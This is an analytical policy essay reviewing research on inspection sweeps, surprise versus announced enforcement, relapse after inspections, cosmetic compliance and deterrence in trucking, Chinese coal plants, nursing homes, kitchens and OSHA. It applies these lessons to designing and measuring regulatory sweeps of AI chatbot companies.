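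The German police got no such bonus, probably because drivers knew exactly when the checks would end. Sherman's evidence for residual deterrence is also thin. It comes from only five case studies, which may not be typical because they are the ones in which someone kept collecting data. Police also change other things during these operations, and crime often falls on its own after the unusually bad spell that prompted the crackdown. Sherman treated his idea as a hypothesis and proposed an experiment to test it, using Minneapolis as an example.

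### Coal plants and the inspectors from Beijing

The Chinese evidence is closer to the regulation of companies, because the targets were industrial firms and the penalties were serious. Between December 2015 and late 2017, China's central government sent environmental inspectors to every province in five rounds. Each team stayed for about a month, made unannounced visits to firms and took complaints from residents. Inspectors punished more than 29,000 companies, imposed fines of 1.4 billion yuan (about $224 million) and held almost 18,000 officials accountable.

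Karplus and Wu (2019), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, studied 973 coal power plants in 89 cities. They asked officials and plant operators in two provinces when they had learned of the inspections. The earliest to learn knew six weeks ahead, but most heard only a few days before the inspection team arrived. These inspections therefore fall between an announced sweep and a surprise one. Everybody knew once the team was in town, but no plant knew whether or when it would be visited.

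Karplus and Wu took hourly sulphur dioxide readings from the public air monitor nearest each plant. They compared plants in the inspected cities with plants in cities where no team was present, and weighted the comparison plants to resemble the others in ownership, age and earlier pollution. While the inspectors were there, sulphur dioxide fell by about 22–24% (25–27 log points in the paper).

When Karplus and Wu compared average pollution across whole cities, the inspected cities were back in line with the others about eight weeks after the inspectors left. In their more careful estimates for individual plants, pollution took 24 to 36 weeks to return fully to its old level.

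The published version, *Dynamic responses of SO(2) pollution to China's environmental inspections* (Karplus and Wu, 2023), reports a weaker reversal. Sulphur dioxide at plants in the inspected cities was 25–52% lower than in cities that the teams had not yet reached, and it reverted by 54–62% on average after the inspections, so the plants seem to have lost more than half of the improvement but not all of it. The claim that pollution was back to normal within two months rests on the faster estimate in the earlier version.

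About 80% of the plants already had scrubbers, devices that remove nearly all the sulphur dioxide from the exhaust, so they could cut pollution during the inspections just by running them. Pollution came back afterward because running a scrubber takes labor and energy, and a plant saves money whenever it leaves the device off.

The plants also produced slightly less electricity. Karplus and Wu couldn't observe output directly, so they estimated it from nitrogen oxides, which rise and fall with the amount of coal a plant burns, and excluded plants that filter these gases. By this measure, output fell by 3–7% during the inspections, then stayed 3–6% above its earlier level for nearly six months. Chinese power plants work to annual production schedules, and some had apparently postponed production, along with the pollution it causes, until the inspectors left.

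Plant managers knew how to run a scrubber, and they stopped when it was no longer in their interest. If the inspectors had taught them something new, the plants should have stayed clean afterwards, so ignorance was evidently not the main problem.

State-owned plants that answered to the city government or a lower authority relapsed more slowly than those that answered to a province or to Beijing. City environmental officials, who do the everyday enforcement, have little power over a plant whose owner outranks them. Sulphur dioxide is also invisible, so a regulator can't easily tell when a plant has switched its scrubber off. A plant owned by the central government could therefore expect very little trouble once the central inspectors left.

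Complaints from residents did not make the improvement last either. Plants that drew complaints cut their pollution more than others during the inspections but returned to their old levels faster. Residents did not particularly single out the dirtier plants. This is a reason for caution about public complaint channels, such as the one China's internet regulator opened for its 2026 AI campaign, because problems with AI may be even harder for the public to see than pollution.

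Air monitors can't fully isolate one plant's emissions because they also pick up pollution from other sources. In Henan province, Karplus and Wu could check the monitor readings against instruments inside the smokestacks, and the two matched well. Plants in the comparison cities may also have cleaned up a little when they heard about inspections elsewhere. If so, the study understates the effect during the inspections.

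### The dispute over lasting effects

Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that the same Chinese inspections had a more durable effect. In *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, they report that air quality improved in the inspected provinces and that some of the gain persisted, mainly for sulphur dioxide and coarse particles (PM10). They combined difference-in-differences with regression discontinuity, which here looks for a sudden change in pollution at the time of the inspection.

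The studies of city air disagree about which pollutants fell. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* also used regression discontinuity and found reductions in coarse and fine particles and carbon monoxide, but not in sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide or ozone. Lin, Long and Yi (2021), in *Has central environmental protection inspection improved air quality?*, used difference-in-differences on daily data from 291 cities and found that sulphur dioxide, nitrogen dioxide and both kinds of particles fell, while ozone rose.

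The studies may conflict largely because they measured different things. City air contains exhaust from traffic, smoke from heating and dust from building sites as well as emissions from power plants. Suppose a city responds to the inspectors by permanently closing a few hundred small coal boilers, while its power plants run their scrubbers for a month and then switch them off. A study of the city's air would correctly find a lasting improvement, and a study using the air monitor next to a power plant would correctly find that pollution rose again.

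Whether the inspections appear to have worked also depends on which pollutant researchers measure. *Does the “Miracle Drug”* notes that the pollutants that fell were the ones on which the central government mainly assessed cities. Local officials who will be scored on particles have a strong reason to reduce them. A researcher who measured only ozone would conclude that the inspections had failed.

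A separate study, *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance* (Shen, Wang and Zhang, 2023), looked at which firms broke the rules. In the period it covered, a city's environmental bureau depended on the city government for its budget, and the city government wanted to protect the firms that contributed most to the local economy. A large firm could therefore expect the bureau to overlook its violations. Before the central inspections, the more a firm contributed to its city's industrial output, the more often it violated emission standards. This relationship disappeared after the inspections.

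Shen and colleagues attribute the change to repetition. They call a campaign "regularized" when it comes in waves over several years, with no fixed interval between them, so firms and local officials face the threat of another wave even when no inspectors are present. In the published version, Shen, Wang and Zhang (2025) report that the gap between influential firms and others narrowed both during the inspections and between them. A sweep that the regulator renews at random would rely on the same threat, and this finding is the most encouraging evidence that repeated campaigns can produce more than a series of short clean-ups.

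But the gap between firms can shrink without pollution falling. Suppose large firms averaged ten violations a year and small firms four. The gap would close if the large firms fell to four, and the air would be cleaner. It would also close if both groups ended up at seven, but with equal numbers of large and small firms, the total number of violations would stay the same.

Counting violations also misses changes in emissions that don't cross the legal limit. If the limit were 100 units, a plant that emitted 40 during an inspection and 90 afterwards would have more than doubled its pollution without breaking the rule. Karplus and Wu would record a relapse at this plant where Shen and colleagues would record perfect compliance, so the two studies could be describing the same firms.

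Timing might explain part of the disagreement. When the inspections began, nobody knew whether they would happen again. The government did not announce a repeat until December 2017, after the first cycle was over, and in 2018 it sent teams back to see whether firms had corrected the violations found earlier. Karplus and Wu's data end in May 2018, so most of the relapse they observed took place when a plant manager could reasonably believe that the inspectors would not return.

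The 2023 paper by Shen and colleagues covers 2014 to 2018, so its data, too, come mostly from before the government promised to return. The expectation of another visit can therefore explain the result only if firms formed it early, perhaps by watching the teams move from province to province for two years. That is plausible, but a better test would compare firms' behavior after the first visit with their behavior after the second and third.

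Dong, Ran and colleagues (2024) argue in *Recentralization and the long‐lasting effect of campaign‐style enforcement* that a campaign's effect can last beyond the short term when the central government holds real as well as formal power over enforcement. This fits the pattern among the power plants. The plants that relapsed fastest were those that only a higher government could control, but that government had stopped checking. It seems to matter that somebody with power over the firm keeps checking after the campaign ends.

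The plant-level evidence deserves the most weight on what firms do after inspectors leave, because it follows the same plants through the whole period. It suggests that plants partly relapse, and fairly quickly, after a first inspection. The case for lasting improvement is stronger for cities as a whole and for firms that have come to expect another visit.

### Why some improvements lasted longer

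The cost of continuing to comply explains part of the pattern, but the coal plants don't fit it neatly.

| What people changed | Cost of keeping it up | How long the improvement lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Trucking firms repaired their vehicles | Little until the parts wear out | Up to a month after the blitz |
| Truck drivers followed rules on hours and records | Driving time, every day | Two weeks in total |
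| German motorists slowed down | Travel time, on every trip | Gone the next day |
| Chinese power plants ran their scrubbers | Labor and energy, every day | Faded over several months |

A plant that paid to run its scrubber every day had as much reason to stop as a motorist had to speed up, but pollution took months to return to its old level. This is probably because the pressure ended less clearly for the plants. A German driver knew that the checks would be over at the end of the day. A Chinese plant manager would have been rash to switch off the scrubber the week the inspectors left, because the team then sent its findings to the province, the city had 30 days to submit a plan for fixing every problem, and provincial leaders had to publish updates on progress.

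Firm size also mattered among the truckers, because a large fleet had no cheap way to avoid the checks. Large Chinese power plants had no such reason to stay clean, since they could save money by turning off one device and still sell electricity. Whether a large company's correction lasts therefore seems to depend less on the company's size than on how easy the correction is to undo.

### How AI products differ

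Some corrections to an AI product, such as built-in labels on images, resemble a brake repair, while others, such as a filter that checks each answer from a chatbot, are more like a scrubber. The filter uses computing power every time it runs and blocks some answers that customers want, and the company can loosen it in minutes without anyone outside noticing. The evidence from coal plants suggests that a company may do so after a sweep, especially if the ordinary regulator has little power over it.

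Even a correction that costs nothing to keep may not last, because AI products change much faster than trucks. A repaired brake stays on the truck, but an AI company may replace the model behind its chatbot several times a year, and a safeguard that worked on the old model may fail on the new one. The company could then relapse without deciding to, unless somebody repeats the tests at each update, so the cost of testing recurs.

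AI companies can also avoid a national sweep at less cost than truckers can avoid an inspection blitz, unless customers leave for a rival in the meantime. A parked truck earns nothing, but an AI company can switch a feature off in one country and keep selling it everywhere else.

The chance of being inspected would also vary more among AI companies than among truckers. During Roadcheck, with 20,000 inspections a day and between 1 and 3 million trucks on the road, a truck's daily chance of inspection was at most about 2%. A regulator could examine each of the ten most popular chatbots in a single week, so their makers would have to treat an inspection as nearly certain. The makers of thousands of smaller apps would face a low chance, much as the truckers did.

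For researchers, AI differs most from trucking and power generation in how hard compliance is to measure. A truck inspector needs about half an hour per vehicle and applies the same standard to each. Karplus and Wu could see the power plants relapse only because public monitors recorded sulphur dioxide every hour, whether or not inspectors were present. AI products have no comparable monitors. Researchers could build a rough substitute by sending the same test questions to the same chatbots every week before, during and after a sweep. They would need to vary the wording, since a company that recognised the questions could prepare answers.

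## Evidence on firms that can foresee an inspection

The main objection to giving firms notice is that they may improve only for the inspection. A restaurant that expects an inspector on Tuesday can clean its kitchen on Monday night, so the inspector's report will describe a cleaner kitchen than usual. This is hard to study because regulators usually see how a firm behaves only while they are inspecting it. Economists have instead used payroll records, crash reports and quirks in inspectors' schedules.

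### Nursing homes between inspections

Inspectors visit each American nursing home about once a year without advance notice. But 74% of inspections take place 40 to 60 weeks after the previous one, so a manager can be fairly sure that nobody will come in week 25. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, measured how much effort homes put into care in each week of this cycle between 2017 and 2019. Their index relies mostly on payroll records of staff hours per resident. It also includes the share of residents not given antipsychotic drugs, which some homes use to subdue people.

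Effort jumped in the week of the inspection, as homes called in extra staff. It then declined gradually but stayed above its usual level for about 20 weeks. It reached a low in the middle of the inspection cycle and rose again as the next inspection approached. Homes in states with shorter cycles raised their effort sooner, which suggests that managers were timing it to when they expected the next inspection.

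Residents' chances of surviving the next four weeks followed the same U-shape. Residents in the middle of the cycle had been no sicker before admission, so the difference probably comes from the care they received. The difference is small for any one resident, but American nursing homes have more than a million residents. Gandhi and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation more effort reduces deaths by 5.4%, and effort varied over the cycle by only about 0.15 of a standard deviation, which implies a change in the death rate of less than 1%.

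No regulator has tried random timing on these homes, so Gandhi and colleagues simulated it with a model fitted to the homes' past behavior. In the model, the threat of inspection under the present schedule saves 886 lives a year. The same number of inspections would save another 92 if a visit were equally likely every week. This gain of about 10% is as much as the regulator would get from making 10% more inspections. Gandhi and colleagues put the figure at 12% in the November 2025 version of their paper. If homes knew the exact week of each inspection, the inspections would save about 115 fewer lives a year than they do now.

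Random timing works better because nursing homes respond strongly to a small risk of inspection and only a little more to a large one. In the theory of Eeckhout and colleagues, police should spread their checks evenly when people respond this way, whereas a sweep concentrates them. On this evidence, a sweep would be a poor way to maintain nursing standards, which depend on how many people are on shift every day of the year.

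The evidence from the 20 weeks after an inspection is more encouraging for sweeps. Inspectors may return up to three times in that period to check whether a home has corrected the faults they found, and homes apparently don't relax completely until those visits are over. Some of the extra effort may just be the corrections themselves.

Inspection results can still be useful when firms prepare for them. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* (Chen and Dillender, 2025) concluded that nursing homes' ratings are unlikely to show how good the homes are, because homes react strategically to inspections. The ratings did, however, predict which homes were better than others. A regulator could therefore use the results of an announced sweep to choose which firms to revisit, even if it couldn't trust them to show how well firms behave.

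### Kitchens with and without warning

Many hotels, grocery stores and food courts in Los Angeles County contain several separate food businesses. Sometimes an inspector checks several of them on one day, so all but the first may know that an inspector is in the building. On other days the inspector checks only one, which gets no warning. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) used this difference to isolate the effect of surprise. It compared each business with itself on the two kinds of day, so the result isn't skewed by some businesses always being cleaner than others.

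The comparison covered 9,545 inspections of 1,913 businesses. When a business was the only one the inspector checked at its location, the inspector found 7.75% more violations and 16.27% more "major critical" violations, the county's most serious kind. The average was about 3.9 violations per inspection, up from 3.6. Major critical violations are rarer, so the difference was one extra for every 36 inspections.

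The county might have sent inspectors to a single business because its hygiene was getting worse. Makofske tested for this by controlling for each business's previous score, and the results held. Most of the variation probably arises because the county inspects businesses that serve riskier food more often, so neighbors are due for inspection at different times.

The true effect of surprise is likely to be larger, because the first business gets no warning even when an inspector checks several, and the Los Angeles records don't show which was first. Using Las Vegas records, which include starting times, Makofske found 31% more critical violations when a business was inspected first in a visit than when the same business was inspected later in one.

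These businesses had at most a few hours to prepare. Some food businesses in Maricopa County, Arizona, got more notice during the pandemic. From May 2020 the county inspected places such as hospitals and nursing homes by video call at an agreed time, and kept inspecting most other food businesses in person without notice. Inspectors might miss dirt on a video call that they would notice in person, so Makofske first looked at five rules that they check with a thermometer or a test strip, since these checks work just as well on camera.

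The scheduled inspections found 53% fewer breaches of these five rules, after allowing for changes at businesses that still had surprise visits. The improvement vanished when inspectors returned in person without warning. If staff had learned better habits from the video calls, or had become more careful because of the virus, some of the improvement should have lasted. Managers also seem to have known they would do well, because they could choose before each inspection whether the county would publish their grade, and more of them agreed when the inspection was scheduled.

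The first surprise visits after the video calls found 28% more violations of all kinds than the average before the pandemic, according to the latest version of Makofske's study. Besides helping kitchens hide their faults on the day, appointments had apparently made them less careful the rest of the time, because they no longer expected anyone to walk in.

### Drivers and auditors who know where inspectors will look

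A truck that has just been inspected has only a 4% chance of being inspected again in the following month, according to *Do Safety Inspections Improve Safety?* (Liang, 2023). Using inspection and crash records from 1996 to 2018, Liang found that a truck's accident rate rose by 44.6% immediately after an inspection at a weigh station and stayed high for at least two weeks. Single-vehicle crashes increased the most. Records of fatal crashes listed more speeding, drunk driving and loose cargo, so Liang concludes that drivers took less care after an inspection.

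Accidents rose more after an inspection in states where inspectors kept more regular schedules. In the states with the most predictable weekly schedules, where a regular driver could learn which days had few inspections, accidents rose by an estimated 52%, while in the least predictable states they fell by an estimated 6%. These estimates are for the extreme ends of the range, and states with irregular schedules may differ in other ways that affect safety.

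The 44.6% is probably too high. A truck that has just had a serious crash is in a repair shop and can't pass a weigh station, so the trucks inspectors see will have had unusually few crashes in the days before. Liang repeated the analysis using only crashes without injuries and got a similar result. But the federal definition covers such crashes only if a vehicle needed towing, so many of those trucks would have been off the road too. Liang's estimates for the whole year after an inspection are also much smaller. They add up to about one extra accident per thousand inspections, or roughly 5% of the accidents a thousand trucks would normally have in a year.

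Balthrop and Scott, by contrast, found fewer vehicle violations for up to a month after announced truck blitzes. The results are compatible, because most truckers get through a blitz without an inspection and may still expect one, while Liang followed trucks that had just been inspected. In a three-month sweep of AI companies, those that inspectors visited in the first week might therefore relax first, unless inspectors could visit them again.

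The US allows some air pollution monitors to run only every sixth day. Makofske describes a 2021 study by Eric Zou, who used satellite data to compare pollution on the days these monitors ran with pollution on the days they were off. Pollution near the monitors was lower on the days they ran, though only by 1.6%. After the authorities retired some of the monitors, pollution near them rose on the days they would have run and hardly changed on other days.

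Firms can also shift effort from one piece of work to another. Large accounting firms inspect the work of their own audit teams. *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?* (Aobdia and Petacchi) reports that the partner in charge can predict both when an inspection will come and which client's audit it will cover. The published version, *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, reports that teams concentrated their effort on the audits that inspectors later chose, which made a good rating more likely. Effort returned to its earlier level after a good rating, but after a bad one the team worked harder on that client's later audits.

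Some of the extra work was useful, since the published version finds some improvement in clients' financial reports in the year of the inspection, although the earlier draft had found none. But a company with several products could shift its effort as the audit teams did. If it expected a regulator to test its best-known chatbot in English, it might assign its safety staff to the English version and neglect the Portuguese one.

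### Compliance for show

A nursing home that brings in extra nurses for a week gives better care that week. Cosmetic compliance doesn't produce even a temporary improvement, because the firm changes only what the inspector can see.

The legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that companies have a reason to buy expensive compliance programs that are mostly for show. American law often treats a company more leniently if it has a code of conduct, staff training and similar internal controls, but Krawiec saw little evidence that these prevent misconduct. Courts and regulators can check that a program exists much more easily than they can tell whether it works.

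Companies can end up in this position without intending to deceive anyone. Sociologist Lauren Edelman's *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) examined how employers responded to American civil rights law, which banned discrimination but left unclear what employers had to do about it. Many set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote formal policies, which showed that they took the law seriously, whether or not these measures changed who got hired. *When Organizations Rule* (2011), by Edelman and colleagues, analyzed about a thousand federal court opinions and found that judges had become more willing to treat such structures as evidence of fair treatment. New York City's law on hiring software, which requires employers to publish a summary of a bias audit, carries a similar risk.

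Firms may also adapt to individual inspectors. In Florida, inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations than inspectors who had been there before. Jin and Lee, in *A Tale of Repetition*, attribute this partly to restaurants learning what each inspector cares about. Inspectors also seem to look harder on their first visit, which would explain some of the gap.

Cookie banners allow a direct comparison of appearance and conduct. Websites in the European Union must ask visitors before storing cookies that the site doesn't need to work. Anyone can see whether a banner has a button for refusing, but an auditor has to click it and record which cookies the site then stores to find out whether it does anything.

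For *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024), Ahmed Bouhoula and colleagues wrote software to check whether websites respect a visitor's refusal of cookies, and ran it on 97,000 sites popular in the EU. Of the sites that let visitors refuse, 65.4% probably collected their data anyway, though the software had to guess what each cookie was for. An inspector who only looked for a refusal button would have passed all of these sites on that point. The review of cookie banners by Britain's privacy regulator would miss the same problem if it checked only for the button.

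Even among technical audits, the result depends on how much the auditor checks after the visitor makes a choice. Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos tested 560 websites for *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (2020) and found that 27, about 5%, recorded consent after the visitor had refused. This is far below the later figure, but the samples and tests differ. Checking the recorded choice misses sites that record a refusal correctly and still store the cookies.

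A chatbot's sign-up page and what the chatbot then tells a child are comparable to a cookie banner and the cookies a website sets. A company could add an age question that accepts any answer, or block the exact phrases in a regulator's published examples while the chatbot still answers the same requests when they are worded differently.

### What a sweep adds

Supporters of announced sweeps can reply that most of this evidence concerns routine checks, which firms would have faced anyway. A sweep adds checks and draws managers' attention to a rule they may have ignored. The regulator also usually announces only the period of the sweep, not the date of each visit.

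More inspections can make up for the loss of surprise. In the nursing home model, 25% more inspections would save about 973 lives a year even if every home knew the exact week of its inspection, compared with 886 under the present schedule. Keeping the present number of inspections but making them random would save 978.

But the sweep's checks have to be in addition to the regulator's usual visits. If a regulator staffs its sweep by cancelling visits during the rest of the year, firms face a more predictable schedule and no more inspections than before. In the model, this is worse than the present system. The Arizona kitchens illustrate the risk, since appointments had replaced surprise visits there.

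More inspections don't always reduce harm. Makofske cites a 2018 experiment by Esther Duflo and colleagues that doubled the number of environmental inspections at some Indian factories. The factories noticed the extra scrutiny, and inspectors cited them for violations more often, but their average emissions did not fall.

The reply holds best when firms can use the notice to fix the problem properly. Truckers who know the date of an inspection blitz weeks ahead can book repairs, and an AI company with eight weeks' notice could retrain a model or build an age check that works.

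Longer notice also gives a firm more time to make itself look compliant. A regulator can limit this by announcing which harm it will look for but keeping its test questions secret. If it publishes the questions, the concern about cosmetic compliance remains.

The reply is also weak on what happens after the sweep, when the extra checks and attention are gone. The evidence from nursing homes and audit teams suggests that the regulator should promise repeat visits to firms that did badly. Firms that did well also need some chance of another visit, because a good rating led the audit teams to return to their old level of effort.

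### How to measure a sweep of AI chatbots

A regulator that wants to stop chatbots from helping children get nicotine might announce a three-month sweep. To measure its effect, testers would open ordinary accounts, say they are thirteen and ask for help buying vapes. They would record the share of conversations in which the chatbot gives usable advice, even if a warning appears above it.

The Arizona study is a good model because it used the same tests throughout, had a comparison group and ended with a surprise check. The chatbot testers would run their covert test before the regulator announces the sweep, during it, and six months after it ends. They need new prompts each time, but if the later ones happened to be harder, the chatbots would seem to have become worse. The testers can avoid this by writing 300 prompts at the start and dividing them at random into three sets of 100. Graders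 shouldn't know which company or round an answer comes from.

The comparison group consists of similar chatbots from companies outside the sweep. During the sweep, the testers also put every chatbot through the regulator's published checklist. The table shows what they might find if all the companies in the sweep responded in the same way. **All of its figures are invented.**

| Invented example | Harmful answers before the announcement | During the sweep | Six months after it | Checklist failures during the sweep |
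|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unswept comparison group | 40% | 36% | 32% | 36% |
| Swept, lasting change | 40% | 16% | 12% | 5% |
| Swept, temporary change | 40% | 16% | 32% | 5% |
| Swept, cosmetic change | 40% | 36% | 32% | 5% |

The share of harmful answers in the comparison group falls by 4 percentage points during the sweep and by 8 in the end, perhaps because newer models are generally safer. If the change at the swept companies lasts, their share falls by 24 points during the sweep and by 28 in the end. Subtracting the comparison group's improvement leaves an effect of 20 points both times.

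If the change is temporary, the effect is also 20 points during the sweep but zero six months later, because the comparison group has improved just as much. If the change is cosmetic, the covert tests show no effect at any time. The checklist failure rate is 5% for all three responses, so it can't be used to distinguish them.

Companies will respond in different ways, so the testers should also look at each chatbot separately. If half of the companies made a lasting change and the other half a temporary one, the average effect would be 20 points during the sweep and 10 points later. The averages would be the same if every company lost half of its improvement after the sweep. The regulator would need to revisit only some of the companies in the first case, but all of them in the second.

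Companies that withdraw a chatbot during the sweep can also distort the average. Suppose 4 of 20 chatbots give harmful answers 80% of the time and the other 16 do so 30% of the time, for an average of 40%. If the worst 4 go offline for the sweep, the average falls to 30%. The testers should report the withdrawals separately and compare the remaining 16 with their own earlier results. They should also ask some harmless questions, such as why nicotine is addictive, because a chatbot that refuses to discuss the subject would otherwise get a perfect score.

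The number of chatbots limits how small an effect the testers can detect. If the standard deviation of the change across chatbots were 15 points, a test with 20 chatbots in each group would have a margin of error of about 9 points. That is precise enough to detect the 20-point effect in the example, but the testers could easily miss a 5-point effect. Asking each chatbot more questions wouldn't help much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between companies.

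## Evidence on firms that see others penalised

Even a large sweep reaches only some of the firms a rule covers, so much of its value depends on general deterrence among the rest. Studies of American workplaces and paper mills found large effects of this kind. But managers remember little about other firms' penalties, and the wider research has found only weak effects of punishment on companies.

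### Press releases about unsafe workplaces

Johnson (2020) studied press releases from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) in *Regulation by Shaming*. OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of US workplaces a year. In May 2009, OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release about any inspection that led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in some regions. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. An earlier draft (Johnson 2017) describes a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, that OSHA fined $73,275. The local paper reported the plant's missing guardrails and makeshift wiring the same day.

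The threshold created a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 is much like one fined $39,000, except that OSHA was more likely to publicise the larger fine. Johnson took workplaces fined just above and just below the threshold, and compared what inspectors later found at nearby workplaces in the same industry. OSHA had not told employers about the threshold, so they had no reason to negotiate for a penalty just below it.

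Inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection within 5 km of a workplace just above the threshold (the usual number is 2.3). But the regional offices did not apply the rule strictly, and crossing the threshold raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. If those extra releases caused the whole improvement, each one prevented about 1.7 violations per inspection (0.40 ÷ 0.24). Johnson reports in the paper's appendix that the effect was smaller over longer distances.

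| Distance from the penalised workplace | Usual violations per inspection | Prevented by a press release | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | 2.3 | 1.68 | 73% |
| Up to 10 km | 2.3 | 0.84 | 37% |
| Up to 25 km | 2.2 | 0.81 | 37% |
| Up to 50 km | 2.2 | 0.66 | 30% |

The 73% figure is very uncertain. Its margin of error runs from 0.4 to 2.9 violations, and the upper end is more violations than there were to prevent. The estimate for 50 km is based on 40 times as many inspections and is probably a better guide.

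Johnson concluded that OSHA would have to make 210 more inspections to achieve as much as one press release. The number can be roughly reconstructed. According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the paper, an ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by 48%. Johnson's data contain about 340 later inspections within 50 km of each penalised workplace. If a release reduced violations at each of those inspected workplaces by 30%, it had the same effect as 340 × 30/48, or about 210, inspections. Within 5 km there are only about 20 inspections per case, which is probably why the 2017 draft, using that distance, put the figure at "at least 40", though even that would make a press release good value for money.

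The improvement reduced injuries and showed no sign of fading over three years, whereas coal plants in China began to relapse within months of an inspection. But OSHA kept issuing press releases throughout, so employers never had reason to think the threat was over, as they would after a sweep's published end date.

Workplaces improved only where labor unions were strong. In those areas a press release prevented about 1.8 violations per inspection within 10 km, while in areas with weak unions the estimate was almost exactly zero. Johnson attributes this to workers using the bad publicity about one employer to demand safer conditions from others. Places with strong unions may differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that employers feared trouble with their workers more than another visit from OSHA. The effect was also larger where the main newspaper was small, and small papers were more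 likely to run the story.

All of this publicity came after an inspection had found a violation, so it is evidence for naming offenders after a sweep, but provides little evidence about the value of announcing the sweep beforehand.

### A fine at one paper mill

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills between 1988 and 1996. In those years, regulators issued 24 fines for water pollution, averaging $48,000 each. In the year after a fine, the chance of a violation fell by about 64% across all the mills in the state, and the other mills improved almost as much as the fined one. In the second year, the chance of a violation across the state was still about 27% lower.

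The two-thirds reduction amounted to only one or two violations prevented in the year after a typical fine, because most mills were already obeying the law most of the time. The average regulator recorded about two violations a year.

Regulators did not time their fines at random. If they tended to fine mills after a spell of high violations, violations might have fallen even without the fine. But such spells lasted no more than about three months, and regulators took more than five months on average to impose a fine, so most of that fall should have come before the fine. The result also depends on just 24 fines from eight regulators, which is a larger worry.

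The mills had to report their own discharges every month. Shimshack and Ward compared months with and without an inspector present and found no sign that mills responded to fines by lying in these reports. Regulators therefore already knew about most violations, and the mills' main uncertainty was whether anyone would punish them. One fine removed much of that uncertainty. Its size mattered much less, since doubling it would have reduced the chance of a violation by only about another 7%.

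### What managers remember

These results imply that some managers hear about a penalty and act on it. For *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005), Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan telephoned 233 American firms to find out how often this happens. They picked eight serious pollution cases that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had announced in 2000 and called firms in the same industry and area as each offender.

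Only 42% of the managers recognised the case when the interviewer described it. While 89% of the managers could remember at least one fine against another company, they had heard of far fewer fines than regulators had imposed and usually underestimated the amounts. 63% said that news of a penalty elsewhere had at some point led them to act. Most had reviewed their environmental programs, and about a third had bought or changed equipment. Thornton and colleagues estimate that 10–20% had acted on the particular case in the interview.

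These answers are hard to reconcile with a 73% fall in violations. If 20% of firms had acted and all of them had stopped breaking the rules, violations would have fallen by about 20%. The 30% fall that Johnson found within 50 km is easier to believe, since a story in the local paper may reach more managers than a national press release. Thornton and colleagues checked 40 of the EPA's releases and found that only ten had received wide coverage, generally because the case involved a fine above $4 million or a long prison sentence.

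Paper mill managers may have needed less publicity to learn of fines against other mills, because the study had only about nine large mills per regulator and a fine against one would have been hard to miss. Most firms in the telephone survey had fewer than 100 employees and many more competitors than the mills did.

The survey also casts doubt on the idea that a penalty works mainly by frightening other firms. Managers who thought regulators were likely to catch and fine an offender were no more likely to have acted than those who did not. Thornton and colleagues suggest that most firms already meant to comply, and that news of a penalty reminded them to check whether they were complying and reassured them that rivals who saved money by cheating would not get away with it. The survey relies on managers' own accounts of what they had done over many years, and some may have overstated their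 diligence. But a reminder could explain why a firm acts even if it cannot later say which case prompted it.

*Motivating Management* (Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan, 2005), a companion study based on longer interviews, found that the overall effect of sustained inspection and enforcement mattered far more than any single case. If that is right, a sweep would help most when it adds to a regulator's reputation for checking, and much less when the agency does nothing else.

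### The wider research on punishing companies

Reviews that combine many studies are less favorable. In *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) found 265 eligible studies on laws, inspections and penalties, and calculated 25 average effects from groups of similar studies. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant. Across ten studies of penalties against companies, the average correlation with less offending was 0.08, which accounts for less than 1% of the differences in offending and could be due to chance.

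Combinations of different kinds of measures did better, with a significant but still small correlation of 0.11 at the company level. Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) reached a similar conclusion from 58 studies in *What Works?*. They recommend consistent inspections with some education for the industry, and expect a mix of measures to work best. This is mildly encouraging for sweeps, which can combine published guidance with inspections and penalties.

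The reviews do not refute the two positive studies. They combine offences as different as price-fixing and water pollution, and few of the studies they cover isolate the effect on firms that only hear about another firm's penalty. Regulators also tend to punish most where firms behave worst, so a simple correlation can hide deterrence. Johnson's comparison around the threshold avoids that problem, but it appeared too late for either review. Simpson and colleagues, however, found stronger effects in the less rigorous studies, so better methods do not always produce stronger evidence of deterrence. Johnson's result deserves more weight than an average of weak studies, but it comes from one agency and one kind of breach.

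### Warning letters and online markets

Sending a warning letter costs a regulator much less than imposing a fine, and the regulator can send hundreds at once. Little is known about whether the letters work. In an abstract that appears in Public Citizen's *Do administrative agency warnings encourage compliance with the law?*, the legal scholar Delcianna Winders calls published data on their effectiveness "virtually non-existent".

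The FTC says that companies "overwhelmingly" correct their advertising quickly after receiving one of its letters. That may well be true, because the recipient knows that the FTC has already looked at its ads. But it isn't evidence of how the recipient's competitors respond.

Regulators sent the paper mills formal notices and orders without a fine 44 times, and Shimshack and Ward could detect no effect on either the mill concerned or its neighbors. The estimate for neighboring mills is precise enough to rule out an effect close to that of a fine. Warnings can have little effect when nothing follows them. In one of the eight cases in the telephone survey, an executive at a Denver electroplating firm let metals run into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years.

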